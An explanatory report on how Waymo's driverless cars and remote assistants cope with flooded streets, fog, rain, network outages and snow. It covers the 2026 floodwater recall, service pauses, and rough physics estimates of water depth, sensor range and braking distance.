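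These rankings are expert opinion, since the specialists did not operate a car with any of the methods. They favoured assistance when the obstruction stays still and is easy to see, and remote driving when the scene keeps changing, the car has to negotiate with other road users, or the route requires many separate decisions. They also noted that an assistant generally cannot adjust an answer after sending it. Assistance suits a short row of cones on a quiet street well, but at a long site where lorries and workers keep crossing the lane, the assistant might have to send a new answer every few metres.

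The tests suggest only that, once a car has stopped and asked for help, a person can get it past many blocked lanes without driving it, provided that the ADS can still detect and avoid people along the way. Every test began after the car had recognised that it needed help, which the Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes may never have done.

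## Flooded streets and other bad weather

A remote assistant can usually tell from a camera image that cones close a lane, but has much more trouble judging the depth of brown water, which the car's sensors cannot measure well either. In 2026, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Texas and Georgia. In San Francisco, cars stopped in flooded streets and held up traffic.

### From San Antonio to San Francisco

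NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first case. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its automated driving system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) adds that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. The recall report does not give the car's speed or the depth of the water.

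| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Waymo pauses its San Francisco service after a flash flood warning |
| 20 April 2026 | A car enters floodwater in San Antonio, and Waymo restricts its operations |
| 24 April 2026 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 20 May 2026 | A car gets stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta |
| 21 May 2026 | Waymo announces pauses in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston |
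| 18 November 2026 | At least five cars get stuck in San Francisco, and Waymo pauses its Bay Area service |
| 23 November 2026 | Waymo pauses the Bay Area service again, before a storm |

Like the San Antonio car, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta misjudged water that spring. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) describes videos of Waymo cars stalling on flooded streets in Austin. In Atlanta, an empty car entered a flooded road in heavy rain and stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it, according to Quartz (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage from Atlanta of a car in water almost up to its headlights. On the same day, Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, rode in a Waymo that drove through flooded roads several times and then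 left her stranded.

Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo had already paused service in San Antonio when it halted service in four more cities. AccuWeather's list also includes Nashville. Waymo paused freeway rides in May to update its software for flooded roads and work zones, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*.

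### What the recall changed

The recall report describes a narrow defect in which the car may slow but not stop on "higher speed roadways" when it detects a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo driving systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives the filing date as 30 April, a day before the date in NHTSA's acknowledgement letter.

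Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident by narrowing the operational design domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls this a software update that addressed the issue, but the recall report describes limits on when and where the cars may drive, not a change in what a car does when it reaches deep water. A car could therefore still drive into a flood Waymo had not anticipated, as the car in Atlanta did a month later.

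Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's work on further software safeguards.

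A car that stops for all standing water would be a nuisance. SFist points to an earlier video of a Waymo stopping in traffic over a small puddle, and guesses that the company overcorrected when it designed the newer software to slow down and continue. Waymo has not confirmed this. If a car can't tell a puddle from a flood, making it stop less readily for puddles also makes it more likely to drive into floods, and making it stop more readily does the reverse.

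### Whether remote staff could have stopped the cars

The public record does not show whether any car asked for help before it entered the water in San Antonio or Atlanta. The recall report does not mention remote assistance, even as part of the remedy. Waymo's recall over freeway work zones a few weeks later did include more remote assistance in its remedy.

A request for help was possible in San Antonio because the car had detected the water, whereas the cars in the closed freeway lanes may have detected nothing unusual. If the San Antonio car sent one, an assistant could have marked the lane as closed.

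The remote operator would have needed the car to wait for her answer. Even at 15 mph, a car covers about 34 metres in five seconds, which could take it into the water before an answer arrives. The ADS should therefore stop before the water's edge and then ask. A remote stop command could stop the car in time only if someone happened to be watching. Once the water had lifted the tyres off the road, a remote driver could not have saved the car either, because steering and braking need the tyres to grip the road.

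Remote staff appear in one account of the November flood in San Francisco. Amy Gutiérrez was riding in a Waymo that stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue while other drivers honked at it. After half an hour of failed attempts, staff remotely got the car into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), which relays her interview with the San Francisco Chronicle. A passenger would see the wheel turn the same way whether an assistant had suggested a path or someone was driving remotely, so her story is not evidence that Waymo's staff drove the car. It does suggest that the ADS, the staff or both had trouble finding a way out that the car would accept.

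### How deep is the water?

A rough calculation shows why a small error in estimating the water's depth matters. Suppose a car weighs 2.2 tonnes and has a flat underside of eight square metres, 17 centimetres above the road. Each ten centimetres of water above that level pushes the car up with a force equal to the weight of 800 kilograms.

- Water 15 centimetres deep does not reach the underside.
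- At 30 centimetres, the water supports about a tonne, nearly half the car's weight, and the tyres have much less grip.
- At about 45 centimetres the car floats, at least until water gets in.

A current makes all of this worse, because it pushes sideways on a car that is losing its grip.

The laser scanner cannot simply measure the water's depth. From a roof two metres high, its beam meets water 20 metres away at an angle of only about six degrees, and calm water reflects much of the light onwards, away from the car. Muddy water scatters or absorbs most of the rest before it can reach the road and return. The ADS may therefore get a gap in its data where the road should be, which suggests that there is water but not how deep it is. Cameras record the surface, which looks much the same whether the water is ten centimetres deep or fifty.

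Maps could help estimate the water's depth, since still water is level. If the road drops two centimetres for every metre towards the bottom of a dip, and the edge of the water is 15 metres before the lowest point, the water there is about 30 centimetres deep. Waymo has not said whether its cars make this calculation. The calculation would miss any changes under the surface. AccuWeather warns that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles or a fast current.

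An assistant can also estimate the water's depth from a parked car. A car's wheel is roughly 70 centimetres tall, so water halfway up it is about 35 centimetres deep. She could also rewind the video to see how far the water rose on the last vehicle that went through. She should be careful with that evidence, because a van may get through water that would stall a car, and other drivers misjudge floods too. On 18 November, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore Boulevards (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

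If none of these clues is visible, the safe answer is that the road is closed. Closing a passable street does little harm if the car has another route, but the operator cannot take back an answer that sends the car into deep water.

### What fog and rain do to the picture

The remote assistant looks through the car's own cameras, so a drop of water on a lens hides the same part of the street from her and from the software. This makes her a less independent check on the software in bad weather than on a clear day.

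Fog can be worked out with a simple formula. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to about 5%. If the visibility is V, the fraction of the contrast that remains at distance d is:

contrast = e^(−3d/V)

Light from a laser scanner has to cross the fog twice, to the object and back, so the exponent doubles to −6d/V. With visibility of 100 metres, the results are:

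| Distance to the object | Contrast left in the camera's view | Laser light that returns, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The scanner may still work at 50 metres, since a good receiver can detect very weak pulses and software can sharpen a faint image. But fog droplets also reflect some light straight back, which can look like an object. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog and rain with little loss. In thick fog the ADS may therefore detect a stopped car that the assistant cannot see on her video. If she tells it the road is clear, the ADS should rely on its radar instead.

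Heavy rain usually leaves visibility of hundreds of metres, and spray from lorries and drops on the lens obscure the view more than the rain itself. Rain and snow also make the video harder to send. Compression saves data by sending mainly what changes between frames, and in a snowstorm nearly everything changes. If the connection cannot carry the extra data, the picture becomes blurred or blocky, and faint details such as a kerb under water are among the first to disappear.

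In the simulator experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, good video seemed to make up for some of the delay in remote driving. Bad weather can degrade the video just as the delay is growing. Remote driving would suffer more than advice, because a remote driver needs a clear picture whenever the car is moving, while an assistant can study a stationary scene and wait for a gap in the spray. Waymo has not published any test of how well its assistants judge a scene in rain or fog, so it's hard to know in what conditions they should stop giving advice.

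### Connections and queues in a storm

A storm can disrupt a mobile network by cutting the power to a mast, damaging a cable or sending thousands of people to their phones at once. These are greater dangers than the rain itself, which does little harm to most mobile signals. The November storm in San Francisco flooded streets and brought down trees. A car that loses its connection in a flood has to choose a safe stopping place without help.

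A storm can also cause a surge of requests like the one during the December 2025 power failure, and in some ways that surge is harder to handle. Waymo can tell the whole fleet that the traffic lights are out in a district, but it cannot describe the depth of floodwater in one message, because one street may be dry while the next is impassable, and both can change within minutes.

Barmann reports that Edward Frazer's ride across San Francisco had already lasted 90 minutes and that the car had pulled over more than ten times, or about once every nine minutes. If 500 cars were having the same trouble and asked for help at every stop, they would send remote assistants about 55 requests a minute. Frazer wrote that he could no longer reach support, "probably too many concurrent calls". His failed calls suggest that Waymo was short of people to answer, but they don't prove that the remote assistants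 had a queue, because passenger support may be separate from the staff who advise the ADS.

### Where a car can safely stop

The usual advice to pull over to the kerb can be poor in a flood. Streets normally slope down from the middle to the gutters so that rain runs off. On a 2% slope, the water is six centimetres deeper at the kerb than three metres further out. A car that parks at the kerb while the water is rising may be afloat half an hour later.

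Stopping in the middle of a flooded road is safer for the car but worse for everyone else. At about 10:20 a.m. on 18 November, a Waymo stopped at Oak and Cole Streets, in front of water spouting from manhole covers. Two lanes were flooded, and a bystander who filmed the car complained that it was blocking the shallowest one. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported a second blockage on Bayshore Boulevard, where the car was disabled in the water.

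On a faster road, the car could also be hit from behind. Suppose a driver doing 40 mph sees a stopped robotaxi 50 metres ahead through heavy rain and takes one second to react. On a dry road, braking at 7 metres per second squared, she would stop after about 41 metres. If the wet surface reduces her braking to 4 metres per second squared, she would need about 58 metres and would hit the robotaxi at about 18 mph. This risk may be one reason to design a car to slow down for water instead of stopping, although Waymo does not give it as one.

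The best place to stop is on higher ground short of the floodwater, out of the traffic. An ADS with a good height map could choose a spot like this before its passenger noticed any water. An assistant can help by suggesting a side street or telling the car to turn back, but only while the car still has a dry way out.

### Who decides to keep the cars off the road

Since neither the ADS nor the assistant can judge floodwater reliably, the main safeguard is to avoid driving where there may be flooding. Waymo can close individual roads on the cars' maps, restrict operations in certain weather, or pause service throughout a city.

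Waymo itself decides when to restrict or pause service in bad weather. AccuWeather reports that the company says it monitors forecasts, official alerts and live weather. Waymo introduced the restrictions of 20 April without an order from federal regulators, four days before its Safety Board decided on the recall. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, discussed the forecast with Waymo for several days before the pause of 23 November, but he thanked the company for "their decision". Since July, local emergency officials in California have been able to order driverless cars out of an area, though the news accounts of the November flood do not mention such an order.

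Official warnings can come too late. Waymo said the storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory, Quartz reported. Waymo also uses other signals, so the lack of a warning does not fully explain why the car was on that road. Measured rainfall should have been one of those signals, but rainfall alone does not show which street has a blocked drain.

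The company had more notice in San Francisco on 18 November. A spokesperson said it had monitored the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars in service. Infobae reports that 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on the city centre that day, the most for that date since 1918. The app announced the pause at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the car stopped at Oak and Cole Streets. Frazer's car had been pulling over for flooded streets before that. Waymo's cars were therefore encountering the flooding well before the service stopped, and ten stops on one journey across the city should have prompted somebody to consider a pause.

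Waymo has acted earlier on other occasions. It paused service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). The company told KTVU that it was responding to a flash flood warning issued early that morning (*Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). On 23 November 2026 it stopped service there at 4 a.m., before the heavy rain and unusually high tides that forecasters expected (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A company can schedule closures of low-lying coastal streets for high tides, which are predictable long in advance, but not for cloudbursts.

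Pausing service early leaves passengers without a ride, sometimes for a storm that turns out to be mild, and some of them will drive themselves through the rain instead. Waymo could reduce these problems by closing streets one at a time. When the first car finds water it cannot cross, an assistant could look at the video and close that block to the whole fleet. That would be a much better use of her time than answering the same question for the next ten cars. She would also need a way to decide when to reopen the block, perhaps using video from a car stopped at a dry point nearby.

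Local knowledge would be useful for this work. When Supervisor Mahmood challenged Waymo in March over its staff in the Philippines, the company's representatives did not think staff location would be an issue in future emergencies, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). They were probably right about dead traffic lights, but local knowledge matters more in floods. Many San Franciscans know that Harrison Street floods between 13th and 15th Streets, where the water was reportedly about three feet deep on 18 November. Waymo needs that knowledge in its maps before the rain starts, though it does not need to hire those residents as assistants.

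Waymo's cars are also still on the road when it announces a pause. During the power failure, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Telling cars to do this in a flood could leave them parked in rising water unless the company has already marked higher places for them to wait. After the November flood, some empty cars drove to charging stations on Wednesday night, before the service reopened on Thursday.

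### Snow

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper adds that the company built its new Ojai taxis to perform better in adverse conditions. Until the tests are finished, Waymo will presumably pause its Denver service during heavy snow, as it does elsewhere during floods.

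Waymo's public explanations of remote assistance mostly cover cones, blocked lanes and dead traffic lights, so it is unclear what an assistant will do on a snow-covered street. She could confirm where the lanes are when snow hides the lines, or recognise that a plough has pushed a bank of snow across a lane. People are generally good at interpreting scenes in this way, but the picture shows her less detail than usual because white snow on a white kerb has hardly any contrast.

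A remote assistant would be a poor judge of grip. A driver in the car can feel the tyres slip, and the ADS can measure the slip from the speed of the wheels, but ice may look like a wet road on camera. Braking from 25 mph takes about 9 metres on a dry road and more than 60 metres on ice that limits deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. An assistant might therefore suggest a path down a hill that is clear of obstacles but too slippery to drive, and the ADS would have to reject it.

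A car that stops on an icy slope may also be unable to get moving again. A remote driver pressing the accelerator would only spin the wheels, and Waymo would have to send a person with a shovel or a tow truck.
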